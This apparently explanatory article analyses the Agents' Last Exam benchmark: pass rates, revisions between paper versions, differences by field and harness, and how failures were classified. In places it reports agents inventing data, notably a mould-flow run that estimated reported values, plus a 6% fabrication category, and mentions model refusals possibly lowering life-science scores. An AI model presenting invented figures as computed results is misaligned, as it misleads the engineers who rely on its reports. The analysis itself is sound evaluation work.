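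Dawn Song, one of the paper's two corresponding authors, has said that every frontier agent scored 0% on the hardest tier, while the other, Yiyou Sun, has said that the top agents pass 2.6%. Song's statement is slightly too strong, because the June table shows that four configurations of leading models did pass a task. It is true of the best-known pairings, in which OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models ran in their own companies' harnesses. Sun's statement is right if "top agents" means those that scored best on this tier. It is not true of all the agents with the highest overall scores, because Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Fable 5, which ranked first and third overall, passed none of the hardest tasks.

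The results table does not show which task each of the four configurations passed, or whether it was the same one. The agents in the main results therefore passed between one and four of the 38 tasks in total. If it was the same task each time, GPT-5.5 passed it with three of its five harnesses and failed it with the other two, Codex and OpenClaw.

A full pass adds 2.6 points to the mean score on this tier. Without it, the four configurations would have had means between about 8.1 and 10.2. Codex had a mean of 11.2 with no full pass, so it earned more partial credit than any of them. Codex's pass rate was lower, but the mean scores do not support the conclusion that it was worse at the hardest work.

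### What can 0 or 1 out of 38 show?

The usual formula for the standard error breaks down here. With a pass rate of zero, it gives an error of zero, as if 38 failures proved that an agent could never pass such a task. An exact calculation starts instead from the chance of the observed result. If an agent has probability *p* of passing each task, and the tasks are independent, its chance of failing all 38 is:

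**(1 − p)^38**

If the agent's underlying pass rate were 2%, it would fail all 38 tasks 46% of the time, and at 5% it would do so 14% of the time. The chance falls to 2.5%, the cut-off for one end of a 95% interval, when the pass rate reaches 9.3%. A result of 0 out of 38 is therefore compatible with an underlying pass rate of 0% to 9.3%. For 1 out of 38, the same method gives a range of 0.1% to 13.8%.

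The two ranges overlap almost completely. Comparing agents directly is no more helpful, because an agent that passes one task and an agent that passes none differ on only that task, and a single difference has to favour one of them even if the two are equally capable. The June data give no reason to think that the four configurations with a pass are better at Last-Exam tasks than the 12 without.

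The difference between tiers is much more certain. If Codex had the same chance of passing a Last-Exam task as it had in Full-Spectrum, 22.7%, its chance of failing all 38 would have been about 1 in 18,000. These tasks really were harder for it, but the team selected them to be harder.

Combining all 16 configurations gives 608 results, but these narrow the range less than 608 independent results would, because the agents took the same 38 tasks and several used the same model. All four passes could have come from one unusually easy task. The ranges also apply only to other tasks the team might have selected in the same way, so they don't estimate how often agents would fail at hard professional work in general.

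### Why do some reports give 26.2% instead of 24.0%?

Some secondary reports use figures from an earlier version of the paper, which gave Codex with GPT-5.5 an overall pass rate of 26.2% and put the average across agents on Last-Exam at 2.6%. That average matches the later 2.6%, which is one task passed out of 38, only by coincidence. The earlier Last-Exam tier had 35 or 36 tasks, so a single pass would have been 2.9% or 2.8%.

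Sun and colleagues revised both the tasks and the results. An earlier version of their appendix differs from the later one as follows.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term tasks | 59 | 67 |
| Full-Spectrum tasks | 55 | 55 |
| Last-Exam tasks | 35 or 36 | 38 |
| Main configurations | 14 | 16 |
| Models compared in OpenClaw | 12 | 14 |
| Highest pass rate with GPT-5.5 | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Mean score, ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 | 48.0 | 45.8 |
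| Mean score, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.3 | 41.8 |
| Last-Exam runs that hit the time limit | 4.4% | 6.4% |

The earlier Last-Exam chart lists 35 tasks in its heading and 36 in its caption. With 36, the three tiers add up to 150, which is probably why the paper still gives the size of the public set as 150 in one place. The later version has two more tasks in Last-Exam and eight more in Near-Term. If the two are new and the eight were already in Full-Spectrum, there are 152 distinct tasks and the tiers add up to 160, as in the June table.

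The later version dates from 11 June or later, because the reference list gives 11 June as the day the team consulted the web pages for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5.

The top score in the earlier appendix is 25.3%, not 26.2%. Either the team revised Codex's score more than once, or the earlier paper was inconsistent. One extra task and one fewer pass could explain the difference, since 39 passes out of 149 tasks is 26.2% and 38 out of 150 is 25.3%.

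The extra tasks alone don't explain the later drop to 24.0%. If Codex had kept its 38 passes and failed both new tasks, it would have scored 25.0%, so it must also have lost one or two passes. GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw also fell, from 23.3% to 21.1%, or from 35 passes to 32, while the best result for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 20.0% to 20.4%. Changes in both directions could come from new runs, corrected scoring code or replaced tasks. The paper's results section gives the new figures but no reason for the revision.

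The average on Last-Exam changed the most. If the 2.6% covered 14 configurations and 36 tasks, it represented about 13 passes, compared with four in the later version. Adding two configurations and two tasks with no new passes would have lowered the average only to about 2.1%, so most of the fall to 0.7% must have come from changes to existing results or from swapping tasks in and out of the tier. The later version's introduction still gives Codex's score on the hardest tier as "under 10%", although the score was 0%. That wording may be left over from a version in which Codex passed something.

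The revision makes little difference when judging how good the agents were in June, because the gap between 26.2% and 24.0% is 2.2 points and the margin of error on Codex's score is 6.8 points either way. It matters more for measuring progress, because a later score looks like a bigger improvement over 24.0% than over 26.2%. The team has since changed the task set again, and Snorkel AI lists a version called ALE v1.1 with 122 tasks.

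## Which occupations and kinds of task did agents do well or badly on?

In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, and lowest in education. But some of these fields have only about two public tasks, so most of the ranking is too uncertain to rely on. Tasks that agents could do from a command line were at most slightly easier than the rest of the exam.

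### Mean scores by field

In a chart by Sun and colleagues, the two models averaged roughly 55 to 85 in the top two fields, about 50 to 55 in business and in law, and below 25 in education. Visual media was also near the bottom in an earlier version of the results. *The Best Agent Passes 2.6% of the Hard Stuff*, a blog post about that version, puts both visual media and education under 30.

These figures include partial credit, so they are comparable with the models' overall mean scores, not with the 24.0% pass rate of Codex with GPT-5.5. The overall means were 40.5 for Fable 5 and between about 38 and 46 for GPT-5.5, depending on the harness. Scores in business and law were therefore some 10 to 15 points above those means.

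The chart averages each model's scores across the harnesses it ran in. GPT-5.5 ran in five, but Fable 5 ran only in Claude Code, so its profile also reflects that harness's strengths and weaknesses. Snorkel AI warns on its archived leaderboard that Anthropic may have served a less capable variant of Fable 5 during testing, in which case the model's scores are too low.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists the number of tasks in each field for the later, 122-task version of the exam. The June set had 152 tasks, so its counts differed, but the later counts are a reasonable guide to which fields have many tasks and which have very few. A dash in the table means the ALE team's written summary gives no score for that field.

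| Field | Mean score in June | Tasks in ALE v1.1 | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | about 55–85 | 19 | ±16 |
| Business and finance | about 50–55 | 19 | ±16 |
| Health and medicine | – | 19 | ±16 |
| Engineering | – | 16 | ±17 |
| Physical sciences | – | 14 | ±18 |
| Life sciences | – | 12 | ±20 |
| Visual media | below 30 (earlier version) | 11 | ±21 |
| Psychology and neuroscience | – | 3 | too few tasks |
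| Education and information | below 25 | 2 | too few tasks |
| Legal | about 50–55 | 2 | too few tasks |
| Transport and safety | omitted from the chart | 2 | too few tasks |
| Social sciences | – | 1 | too few tasks |
| Other | – | 2 | too few tasks |

Agriculture and the environment has no row because v1.1 does not list it separately. In June it had two public tasks.

Fable 5 averaged 40.5 overall, with at least 50 in business and law and at least 55 in mathematics and agriculture. If the June tasks were spread across fields as they are in v1.1, it must have averaged roughly 35 or less across the other fields, which have no individual figures. Those fields include most of the exam's health, engineering and science tasks.

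### Which differences between fields are large enough to trust?

The margins in the table come from the usual formula for an average of *n* task scores:

**margin = 1.96 × standard deviation / √n**

These margins are based on an assumed standard deviation of 35 points. Across the whole public set, the standard deviation for Codex with GPT-5.5 must be at least 32, because it scored 100 on 24% of the tasks and averaged about 25 on the rest. Scores within a single field could vary less, which would make the margins somewhat smaller.

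By this estimate, the safest conclusion is that agents did better in computing and mathematics than in visual media. The gap was more than 30 points in the earlier results, with a margin of error of about 26. Whether agents did better in mathematics or business is less certain. Each has 19 tasks in v1.1, so the margin of error on the difference is 22 points, and the gap could be only a few points.

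The positions of education, law and agriculture are not reliable at all. The June set had at least two legal tasks. One is to calculate legal fees from a billing register. Another, from the Last-Exam tier, is to find inconsistencies between four Chinese regulatory filings about the same share transfer. An agent that scored 100 on the first and 0 on the second would average 50, about what both models scored in law.

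Sun and colleagues have some evidence that the public tasks reflect real differences between fields. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on the full pool of tasks and compared its pass rate in each industry cluster with its pass rate on that cluster's public tasks. The correlation was a strong 0.89, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. But this comparison covers only one configuration, and the full pool includes the public tasks, which raises the correlation a little. Several of the 13 clusters could also swap places in the ranking without lowering the correlation much.

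In the talk that Snorkel AI published, the speakers recommended looking at results by subfield instead of the overall score, because subfield results show developers where to invest. That makes more sense for the team, which has 1,490 task instances, or about 27 per subfield, than for anyone using the public set, which has fewer than three per subfield.

### Tasks within a field can differ more than the fields do

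A field's average also depends on how many of its tasks fall in each of the three difficulty tiers. Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7 on Near-Term tasks and 11.2 on Last-Exam tasks. That gap of more than 50 points is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst fields.

Business and finance has tasks in all three tiers. Near-Term tasks include copying Apple's 2024 balance sheet from its annual report into a fixed format and analysing a marketing experiment. Full-Spectrum tasks include pricing options and sorting 60 Chinese descriptions of operational losses into bank regulators' categories. One Last-Exam task is to rebuild the Fama–French five factors, a standard data series on stock returns, from public sources.

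One task appears in two tiers. The agent has to download Chinese companies' annual reports from a financial website, extract details of their core technical staff and put everything in one spreadsheet. The version with 300 reports is in Full-Spectrum, and the version with 1,500 is in Last-Exam. Both involve the same occupation and skill, but the longer version gives the agent five times as many chances to miss something.

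Agriculture's mix of tiers raises its score, because one of its two tasks is in Near-Term, the other is in Full-Spectrum, and none is in Last-Exam. Codex would average about 50 on two such tasks if both were typical of their tiers, so a score of 55 or more for the field is less impressive than it looks.

In the first of the two tasks, the agent uses ten years of crop records to check which French farm parcels meet a set of crop-rotation rules. In the second, it calculates a vegetation index from a satellite image and summarizes it for each parcel, after correcting a mismatch between the two files' map coordinates. Both are real work in precision agriculture, but they are data processing in Python, so a high score on them is very weak evidence that an agent could, for example, plan a farm's planting or diagnose a crop disease.

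### Did GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 have different strengths?

The paper's chart shows similar profiles for the two models, but the speakers said in the talk's question session that GPT-5.5 led in visual and media work and that Claude models had been weaker in life science. They gave no figures, and differences are hard to establish in fields this small. There are 12 life-science tasks and 11 visual-media tasks in v1.1, so a ten-point gap in either field equals little more than one fully completed task.

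Refusals could produce such a gap in life science even if the models were equally skilled. Suppose Fable 5 averaged 45 on the life-science tasks it attempted but refused two out of 12. Counting those two as zeros would lower its average to 37.5. Fable 5 seems to have left only about five tasks unanswered across the whole exam, but life science is one of the fields where its safety filters were most likely to intervene.

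Refusals are a less obvious explanation for the results in visual media. That field includes animation and effects in Adobe After Effects and building scenes in Unreal Engine, a program for making games. Agents in general scored low there in the earlier results, so visual work was probably difficult for both models.

### Did every agent score below 10% on manufacturing?

The speakers used manufacturing as their main example of work that earlier benchmarks had ignored. They described a sequence in which an agent turns a 2D blueprint into a 3D model, simulates molten plastic filling a mould to predict where a phone shell might fail, and generates tool paths for cutting the part. They said that no agent scored above 10% on "those tasks" and that none fully passed one.

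The mould-flow run in the paper, in which Claude Code with Opus 4.7 earned 47.6% partial credit, seems to contradict the first part of that statement but not the second.

The most likely explanation is that the speakers were giving each agent's average over a group of tasks. An agent that earned 47.6 on one task and zero on the rest would average below 10 if the group had at least five tasks. With only three tasks, one for each step in the sequence, the average would be about 16. But the machining workflow alone has 18 instances and a strict collision check, so a low average over a larger group is plausible.

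Alternatively, the speakers may have based their 10% figure on results that did not include the 47.6% run. That run used mould-flow project 230057, whereas Snorkel AI lists project 220089 as a sample of the public tasks. The team also ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the private tasks, so the 47.6% run could be one of those. The speakers did not say how they arrived at 10%, and either explanation would fit.

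Either way, the claim is about some of the exam's hardest manufacturing tasks. The public mould-flow and machining tasks are both in the Last-Exam tier, where agents averaged about 7 points across all fields. Sun and colleagues' manufacturing field also covers planning production lines, writing control logic and designing quality inspections, and the speakers' figure doesn't show how agents did on those.

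### Were command-line tasks easier?

In June, Codex with GPT-5.5 did no better on tasks that don't need a graphical desktop. It passed 23.3% of ALE-CLI, the command-line subset, compared with 24.0% of the whole public set.

Most other agents did slightly better on ALE-CLI than overall. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard lists both pass rates for 26 of the configurations in the June paper, including a few that the team later reran. Twenty had a higher pass rate on ALE-CLI, mostly by 1 to 2 points. Five had a lower rate, and one had the same rate on both.

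Comparing ALE-CLI with the whole set understates the contrast, because the whole set includes the ALE-CLI tasks. The table instead compares pass rates on ALE-CLI with those on the 47 tasks outside it, first for all tiers and then without the Last-Exam tier. The Codex results are from June, and the others are archived results whose overall pass rate has not changed since then.

| Configuration | ALE-CLI (105 tasks) | Other tasks (47) | ALE-CLI without Last-Exam (85) | Other tasks without Last-Exam (29) |
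|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23% | 26% | 29% | 41% |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 25% | 19% | 29–31% | 28–31% |
| ALE-Claw, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20% | 15% | 25% | 24% |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 19% | 23% | 24% | 38% |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.4 | 13% | 9% | 16% | 14% |

The ranges for ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 allow for its one Last-Exam pass being in either group.

With all tiers included, the three ALE-Claw configurations scored about 5 points higher on ALE-CLI than on other tasks, while Codex and Cursor scored lower on it. Without the Last-Exam tier, ALE-Claw's advantage on ALE-CLI nearly disappears. Last-Exam tasks make up 38% of the tasks outside ALE-CLI but only 19% of those in it, which accounts for most of the difference. With so few tasks, chance could produce gaps as large as any in the table.

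However, removing the hardest tier may correct for too much. If work outside the command line is harder for agents, more of it will end up in that tier, and leaving the tier out will hide the difference. Full-Spectrum, which the team chose for coverage, is a fairer test. There, Codex passed 19.0% of the 42 ALE-CLI tasks and about 35% of the other 13. We would expect the opposite if command-line tasks were easier, but 13 tasks are too few to show that they are harder.

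The split also doesn't cleanly compare typing commands with using a mouse. Some tasks outside ALE-CLI run on Windows but need no graphical program. The two agriculture tasks seem to be examples, since they use Windows file paths and list only Python and its libraries as software. And agents often wrote scripts even when a task came with a graphical program. Comparing tasks that require a mouse with tasks that don't might therefore give a different result.

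### Why was Terminal-Bench so much easier?

Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, and the difference between that and its ALE-CLI result is far too large to be chance. Last-Exam tasks explain only a small part of the difference, since Codex passed just 37.2% of the Near-Term tasks in ALE-CLI. Its mean score on those Near-Term tasks was 68.3, so it averaged about 50 on the ones it did not pass.

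Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to ALE-CLI's harder tasks and longer sessions. In their comparison, Terminal-Bench tasks represent minutes to hours of work and ALE tasks hours to weeks. *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier*, an article about the June results, reports that ALE-CLI covers 40 of the exam's 55 subfields, compared with six for Terminal-Bench and five for SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. The speakers in the June talk said that existing agent benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for about 7% of the US job market.

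These differences occur together, so the comparison can't show which matters most. A useful next step would be to report Codex's pass rate on the ALE-CLI tasks from the six subfields that Terminal-Bench covers. If it were close to 82%, unfamiliar subjects would be the main problem, whereas the length of the tasks or the strictness of the scoring would better explain a rate that stayed near 23%.

### Does uneven training explain the differences between fields?

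Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons why agents did better in some fields than in others. Models may be more capable in some subjects. They may also have had more practice in some fields, because training includes far more tool use in work close to programming than in specialized professional work. The team calls this explanation likely but does not present it as a finding.

The paper's evidence that practice in training explains the ranking is the ranking itself and the fact that two models from different companies share it. The paper has no data on how much practice either model had in each field. The shared ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both models took the same tasks under the same scoring rules. If the education tasks were unusually hard or strictly scored, both models would do badly on them however they had been trained.

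Familiarity with code and command lines could explain the high scores in agriculture, since both tasks there are Python jobs. It explains the ALE-CLI results less well. If it were the main factor, agents should have had a clearer advantage on those 105 tasks than they did. This may be because familiar tools don't help much when an agent lacks the specialist knowledge to use them correctly.

A direct test of the training explanation would compare different kinds of work within the same field, such as health or engineering. The team could compare tasks that are mostly programming with tasks that experts do in specialist software, after checking with the experts that the two groups are equally difficult. If agents did much better on the programming tasks in every field, that would be good evidence for the training explanation.

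## Why did agents fail?

The ALE team classified the failures of only one configuration, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Of these failures, 47% came from choosing a bad plan or stopping too early. Another 25% came from missing specialist knowledge, although the team calls it the main bottleneck. The newer agents on Snorkel AI's leaderboard pass many more tasks than this mid-2026 agent and may fail for different reasons.

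### Five runs that fell short

Sun and colleagues describe five runs in detail, all by this configuration. Three earned partial credit and two scored zero.

In the mould-flow task, the agent set up the Moldex3D simulation properly but estimated some of the values it reported. Its score of 0.4762 equals 10/21, so it may have got 10 of 21 equally weighted values right. Under the published scoring rules, a wrong number is penalised no more than a blank, so estimating could not lower the agent's score. In practice, such estimates could do harm, for example if an engineer chose a moulding machine based on an invented clamping force.

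The orchestral transcription scored 0 because of missing files. The agent found a matching project in Dorico, a music notation program, but the team could confirm only one of the three required files, the MIDI export. The scoring code therefore never checked the notes, so the score does not measure how well the agent can transcribe music.

The other zero was for a visual-effects task. The agent got a clip of a bird in front of a green screen and a reference image of the finished shot. It had to remove the green background (chroma keying) and place the bird over a sky to match the reference. It used the intended editing program, DaVinci Resolve, and exported a video, but it had aimed for any plausible clip of a bird against a sky instead of the arrangement in the reference image. The scoring code compares outlines in sampled frames, requires the bird to be intact and uses a vision model to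 confirm that the agent did some keying. Sun and colleagues don't specify which check produced the zero, but they attribute the failure to misreading the images, not just to trouble with the software.

In the chest X-ray task, the agent had to decide which of two readers had drawn the better box around a suspected area of collapsed lung. It examined only a few of the nine images in detail and judged the rest using the boxes' coordinates and rules of thumb. Its score of 0.333 could mean three correct cases out of nine or one correct table out of three.

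The fifth task was to make a 3D character copy the movements in a reference video. The agent delivered a working animation with a skeleton, but its preview lasted about 4 seconds, while the reference lasted about 13.6. The agent also toned down the movements because larger ones distorted the character's body. It scored 0.4285.

The agent could have noticed at least two of these problems without any expertise. It could have seen that files were missing by listing the output folder, and that the animation was too short by comparing the lengths of two videos. But the team chose these runs to illustrate how the exam works, so these examples don't show how common each kind of failure was.

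### How the team classified the failures

Speakers in a talk that Snorkel AI published said the exam "partially" captures how agents fail. Some tasks score intermediate steps, but for a full diagnosis the team gives AI companies the complete records of their agents' runs.

The paper's team used two language models to look for causes. First, OpenAI's Codex wrote a structured analysis of each failed run, using the log of the agent's actions, the scoring output and other records. It had to cite a specific file for every claim and separate confirmed errors from guesses. Then GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read each analysis and assigned the failure to a category.

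| Group | Category | Share of failures | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach (47%) | Wrong strategy | 30% | The agent broke an explicit instruction or chose a fundamentally wrong method, for reasons other than ignorance of the field |
| | Stopping early | 17% | The agent gave up or did not produce everything required |
| Understanding (31%) | Missing domain knowledge | 25% | The agent lacked specialist expertise |
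| | Fabrication | 6% | The agent invented data or results instead of computing them |
| Execution (22%) | Wrong output format | 10% | The output had the wrong format, location or structure |
| | Bugs | 8% | The agent made errors in logic, calculation or data processing |
| | Graphical interface | 4% | A problem with the tools stopped the agent from working a program or browser |

The shares exclude runs that hit the time limit. GPT-4o was instructed to put graphical-interface failures in a separate group for causes unrelated to the agent's ability, but the published results count them as execution errors. Without them, execution errors account for 18%.

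Sun and colleagues don't give the number of failures, but the configuration fully passed 20 of the 152 public tasks, which leaves 132. If it timed out about as often as Claude Code did overall, the classification covers roughly 125 runs, and each percentage point is a little more than one run.

The categories are best treated as approximate because, to save money, the team did not let Codex read the full transcripts. The action log may be enough to show that a file was missing, but it is less likely to show why an agent used a bad method. That matters for the two largest categories, since one is for agents that didn't know a better method and the other is for agents that knew one but took a shortcut.

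The team also reports no comparison of the labels with human judgment. A test in *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, gives some idea of how reliable such labels might be. In that test, a language model judged from records and screenshots whether each of 120 runs had succeeded. The model agreed with human annotators on 95 runs, while ordinary checking code agreed on 113. The model often missed small errors, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells. Codex's task was easier in one respect, because it could see the score, but explaining a failure is usually harder than detecting one.

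Checking by hand would have been feasible. The ALE team had fewer failed runs to classify than the 160 that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled manually in *GUI vs. CLI*, a comparison of two ways for agents to operate desktop software.

Each failure also gets only one label, even when several fit. The table applies the team's definitions to the five published runs. Its labels are suggestions, not the ones GPT-4o assigned.

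| Run | Score | Labels that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mould-flow analysis | 0.476 | Fabrication, stopping early |
| Orchestral transcription | 0 | Stopping early |
| Chroma keying | 0 | Wrong strategy, missing domain knowledge |
| Chest X-rays | 0.333 | Wrong strategy, stopping early, missing domain knowledge |
| Character animation | 0.4285 | Stopping early, wrong strategy, missing domain knowledge |

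Only the transcription has an obvious single label.

### Was missing knowledge the main bottleneck?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge, not the ability to carry out the work. Only 22% of the failures were execution errors, which reasonably supports the second half of that conclusion. The first half doesn't follow from their categories. They reach it by adding understanding failures (25%) and approach failures (47%) together, but GPT-4o's instructions define an approach failure as one in which the agent understood the field but chose the wrong plan. By that definition, approach failures were not due to missing knowledge, which leaves only the 25% that were understanding failures.

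The best defence of the team's conclusion is that strategy and knowledge are hard to separate. Much of what experts know is which method to use, so an agent that picks a bad method may lack expertise even if it can explain the field's concepts. A professional compositor, for example, would have known to match the reference image in the chroma-key task. Counting every wrong-strategy failure as a knowledge failure would raise the knowledge share to 55%, and counting half of them would raise it to 40%.

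However, the instructions favoured the knowledge category. GPT-4o had to choose missing knowledge if the answer to "Would a domain expert have avoided this mistake?" was yes. Every task comes from a project that an expert had completed, so the answer could be yes for almost any failure, including a forgotten PDF. GPT-4o evidently did not apply the question that literally, but the wording makes it more likely that 25% is too high.

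The data also don't show whether wrong strategy or missing knowledge, the two largest categories, was the more common cause of failure. Wrong strategy led by 5 percentage points, but with about 125 failures, the 95% margin of error on that gap is about 13 points, even if every label is correct.

Claude Opus 4.7 fully passed about 11 more public tasks in Cursor than in Claude Code, which also counts against the team's conclusion. The model was the same in both harnesses, so unless the gap was chance, some of the classified failures came from how the agent worked, not from what the model knew. The team did not classify runs by GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5, so those models may have failed for different reasons.

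Elsewhere, the paper makes a broader claim that fits the evidence better. It attributes most of the variation in scores to the model's "reasoning and domain knowledge", and traces both understanding and approach failures to the model's capability. This explanation allows for an agent that knows enough but plans badly or doesn't finish.

Stopping early and wrong output formats together account for 27% of the failures, slightly more than missing knowledge. An agent could catch many early stops and format errors by comparing its output folder with the task description before finishing. Some would remain, since an agent may stop early because it doesn't know what to do next. To reduce failures from missing knowledge, developers need more training material from specialized fields.

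### Did agents fail because they avoided graphical software?

Graphical software is the primary tool in about 52 (34%) of the public tasks, but clicks, screenshots and other desktop actions made up only a small share of most configurations' tool calls. Agents mostly wrote scripts or ran commands.

One figure is a share of tasks and the other is a share of actions, but the contrast between them is probably real. Work in a graphical program takes many clicks and screenshots, while one script can do the same job in a single call. If agents had done a third of the tasks mainly through the screen, desktop actions should have made up a large share of the total.

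Sun and colleagues suggest that agents fall back on improvised scripts because they lack specialist knowledge. Speed may be another reason, since the speakers in the talk estimated that working through a graphical interface is about 50 times slower than using the command line. Most of the harnesses were also built for programming, where scripts are the normal way to work. An agent could therefore prefer a script even if it knew the specialist program well.

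Agents can succeed using scripts, as they did on the brain-imaging tasks they passed without the 3D viewer. However, the 4% of failures attributed to graphical interfaces doesn't show how often agents failed because they didn't use the right graphical program. That category covers attempts that went wrong because of the tools. An agent that failed because it never opened the right program would probably be counted under wrong strategy or missing knowledge.

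The team could investigate this by using its existing logs to compare runs on the same task that did and did not use the intended program. The paper gives only the overall mix of tool calls. Two experiments on other benchmarks provide more direct evidence, although their tasks are shorter and less specialized than ALE's.

The comparison in *OpenComputer* is closer to ALE's conditions. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 343 tasks chosen because an agent could do them either through the screen or with code. The model completed 73.0% working only through the screen and 67.2% in Claude Code, where it could use commands and write Python scripts. The 5.8-point difference is within the margin of error, which is about 7 points if the two results are treated as independent. The model was also much faster in Claude Code, averaging 141 seconds per task compared with 622. So on work that scripts can do,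 the agent lost few passes, if any, by avoiding the screen.

Zhou and colleagues found a much larger gap. They revised tasks from the same collection and added others, for a total of 440 in 18 programs. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% of them through the screen and 24.3% from the command line. However, the command-line agents had to use a fixed set of ready-made commands for each program, and the rules barred them from editing the output files directly with their own scripts. ALE has no such general ban. The effect is clear in spreadsheets, where Opus 4.7 completed 63.9% of tasks through the screen and 5.6% with the commands, even though a short Python script can often edit a spreadsheet directly.

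The main problem was that the commands covered too little of what the programs could do. The original set could satisfy only 37.6% of the scoring checks. The researchers then used those checks to find and add missing commands, which raised the pass rate of Codex with GPT-5.5 from 48.2% to 69.3%. The best agent using the screen had passed 59.1%. Because the researchers used the scoring checks to choose the new commands, 69.3% is an upper limit and not a fair estimate of ordinary performance. The result still shows that an agent can do well without the screen if it has another way to reach the functions it needs.

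For ALE, this suggests that avoiding graphical software hurts agents only in some tasks. An agent can analyse satellite data just as well in Python, but it can't easily replace Moldex3D's simulation with its own script and get every result within 1% of the reference. A script alone also can't pass the creative tasks that require a screenshot of the program.

The published runs are also mixed. In the mould-flow, transcription and chroma-key tasks, the agent used the intended program and still fell short, so avoiding the program can't explain those failures. The chest X-ray run is the best example of the opposite. The agent could read the coordinates of the two boxes as text, but it needed the images to choose between them, and it stopped looking at them closely after a few cases.

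## How much did the model, the harness and spending matter?

In June, changing the model usually affected the pass rate more than changing the harness did. Sun and colleagues put the ratio at about three to one, but that ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses they compared. Among the leading models, the two choices mattered about equally. Spending varied much more than scores did. Agents with pass rates between 20% and 24% cost from $87 to $2,402 to run.

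### Where the three-to-one ratio comes from

Pass rates on Agents' Last Exam varied more across models than across harnesses. In the OpenClaw harness, 14 models ranged from 4.3% (Grok 4.3) to 21.1% (GPT-5.5), a difference of 16.8 points. With GPT-5.5 as the model, five harnesses ranged from 19.1% (Droid) to 24.0% (Codex), a difference of 4.9 points. With Claude Opus 4.7, three harnesses ranged from 13.2% (Claude Code) to 20.4% (Cursor), a difference of 7.2 points. The range across models was 3.4 times as wide as the harness range for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 times as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.7.

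The range between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen as more results are added, so it is fairer to compare the five harnesses with five models than with all 14. Across every possible set of five models, the range in OpenClaw averages 11.6 points. For sets of three, it averages 8.4 points.

| Model | Harnesses compared | Range across harnesses | Average range across as many models | Ratio |
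|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 4.9 | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (the team's three) | 3 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 0.6 |

The five-harness row for Opus 4.7 also includes its pass rates in OpenClaw (15.1%) and Droid (12.8%), which the team reports but leaves out of its harness comparison. The Droid result may be too low because of a technical problem. In Droid, Opus 4.7 spent only 5 hours on all 55 Full-Spectrum tasks and passed 3.6% of them, while GPT-5.5 spent 22 hours on the same tasks. On the Near-Term tier, Opus 4.7 did about as well in Droid as in other harnesses.

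The choice of models also widens the gap. The 14 models range from the strongest of mid-2026 to cheap ones such as MiniMax M2.7, while most of the harnesses are established commercial products. Including a badly designed harness would have made harnesses look more important. Someone choosing an agent for difficult work would probably consider only the best few models, and the top five in OpenClaw span just 7.0 points, which is between the harness ranges for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

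Some of the score differences between harnesses may come from chance variation between runs or from unequal thinking budgets. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at a medium setting in Cursor and a high setting in ALE-Claw, OpenClaw and Droid. Cursor still scored slightly higher than Droid, but this doesn't show how Cursor would have scored at the high setting.

### Why did GPT-5.4 do so badly in Codex?

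GPT-5.4 passed 20.5% of tasks in OpenClaw, 11.8% in ALE-Claw and 7.2% in Codex. The difference between OpenClaw and Codex is about 20 tasks, far too many to attribute to chance. It is also larger than the range across harnesses for either GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, the only two models in the team's analysis.

GPT-5.5 got its highest pass rate in Codex, so the harness itself was not poor. The problem must involve this particular pairing or the way the team ran it.

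| GPT-5.4 in | Near-Term pass rate | Near-Term mean score | Average on failed Near-Term tasks | Last-Exam mean score | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 33.6% | 57.8 | 36 | 7.3 | 607 million |
| ALE-Claw | 20.9% | 44.3 | 30 | 8.1 | 1,098 million |
| Codex | 13.4% | 22.8 | 11 | 0.0 | 223 million |

In Codex, GPT-5.4 usually earned almost nothing on the tasks it failed, and it averaged 0.0 on Last-Exam, the hardest tier. A generally weak agent would probably earn more partial credit. Grok 4.3 in Grok CLI had a slightly lower overall pass rate, but it averaged about 24 on the Near-Term tasks it failed and 2.3 on Last-Exam.

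This pattern suggests that many of the Codex runs delivered no usable files. They may have ended too soon, or the agent may have saved its work in the wrong place. The agent spent an average of 22 minutes and 1.8 million tokens on each Last-Exam task, so the runs did not just crash at the start. A low thinking budget could also explain the pattern, since the agent used few tokens overall. Counting the empty output folders would help decide between these explanations. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard has no row for GPT-5.4 in Codex. A faulty result could explain the omission, but the leaderboard gives no reason for it.

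Leaving Codex out does not fully resolve the discrepancy, because GPT-5.4 still scored 8.7 points lower in ALE-Claw than in OpenClaw, with a high thinking budget in both. That gap is just outside the 95% margin of error of 8.2 points if the results are treated as independent. Sun and colleagues describe the two harnesses as comparable, which was true for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, as both scored only slightly higher in ALE-Claw. One of the team's changes to OpenClaw, such as the shorter standing instructions or the helper agent for the screen, may have suited those models but not GPT-5.4.

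### Did a larger study find the same thing?

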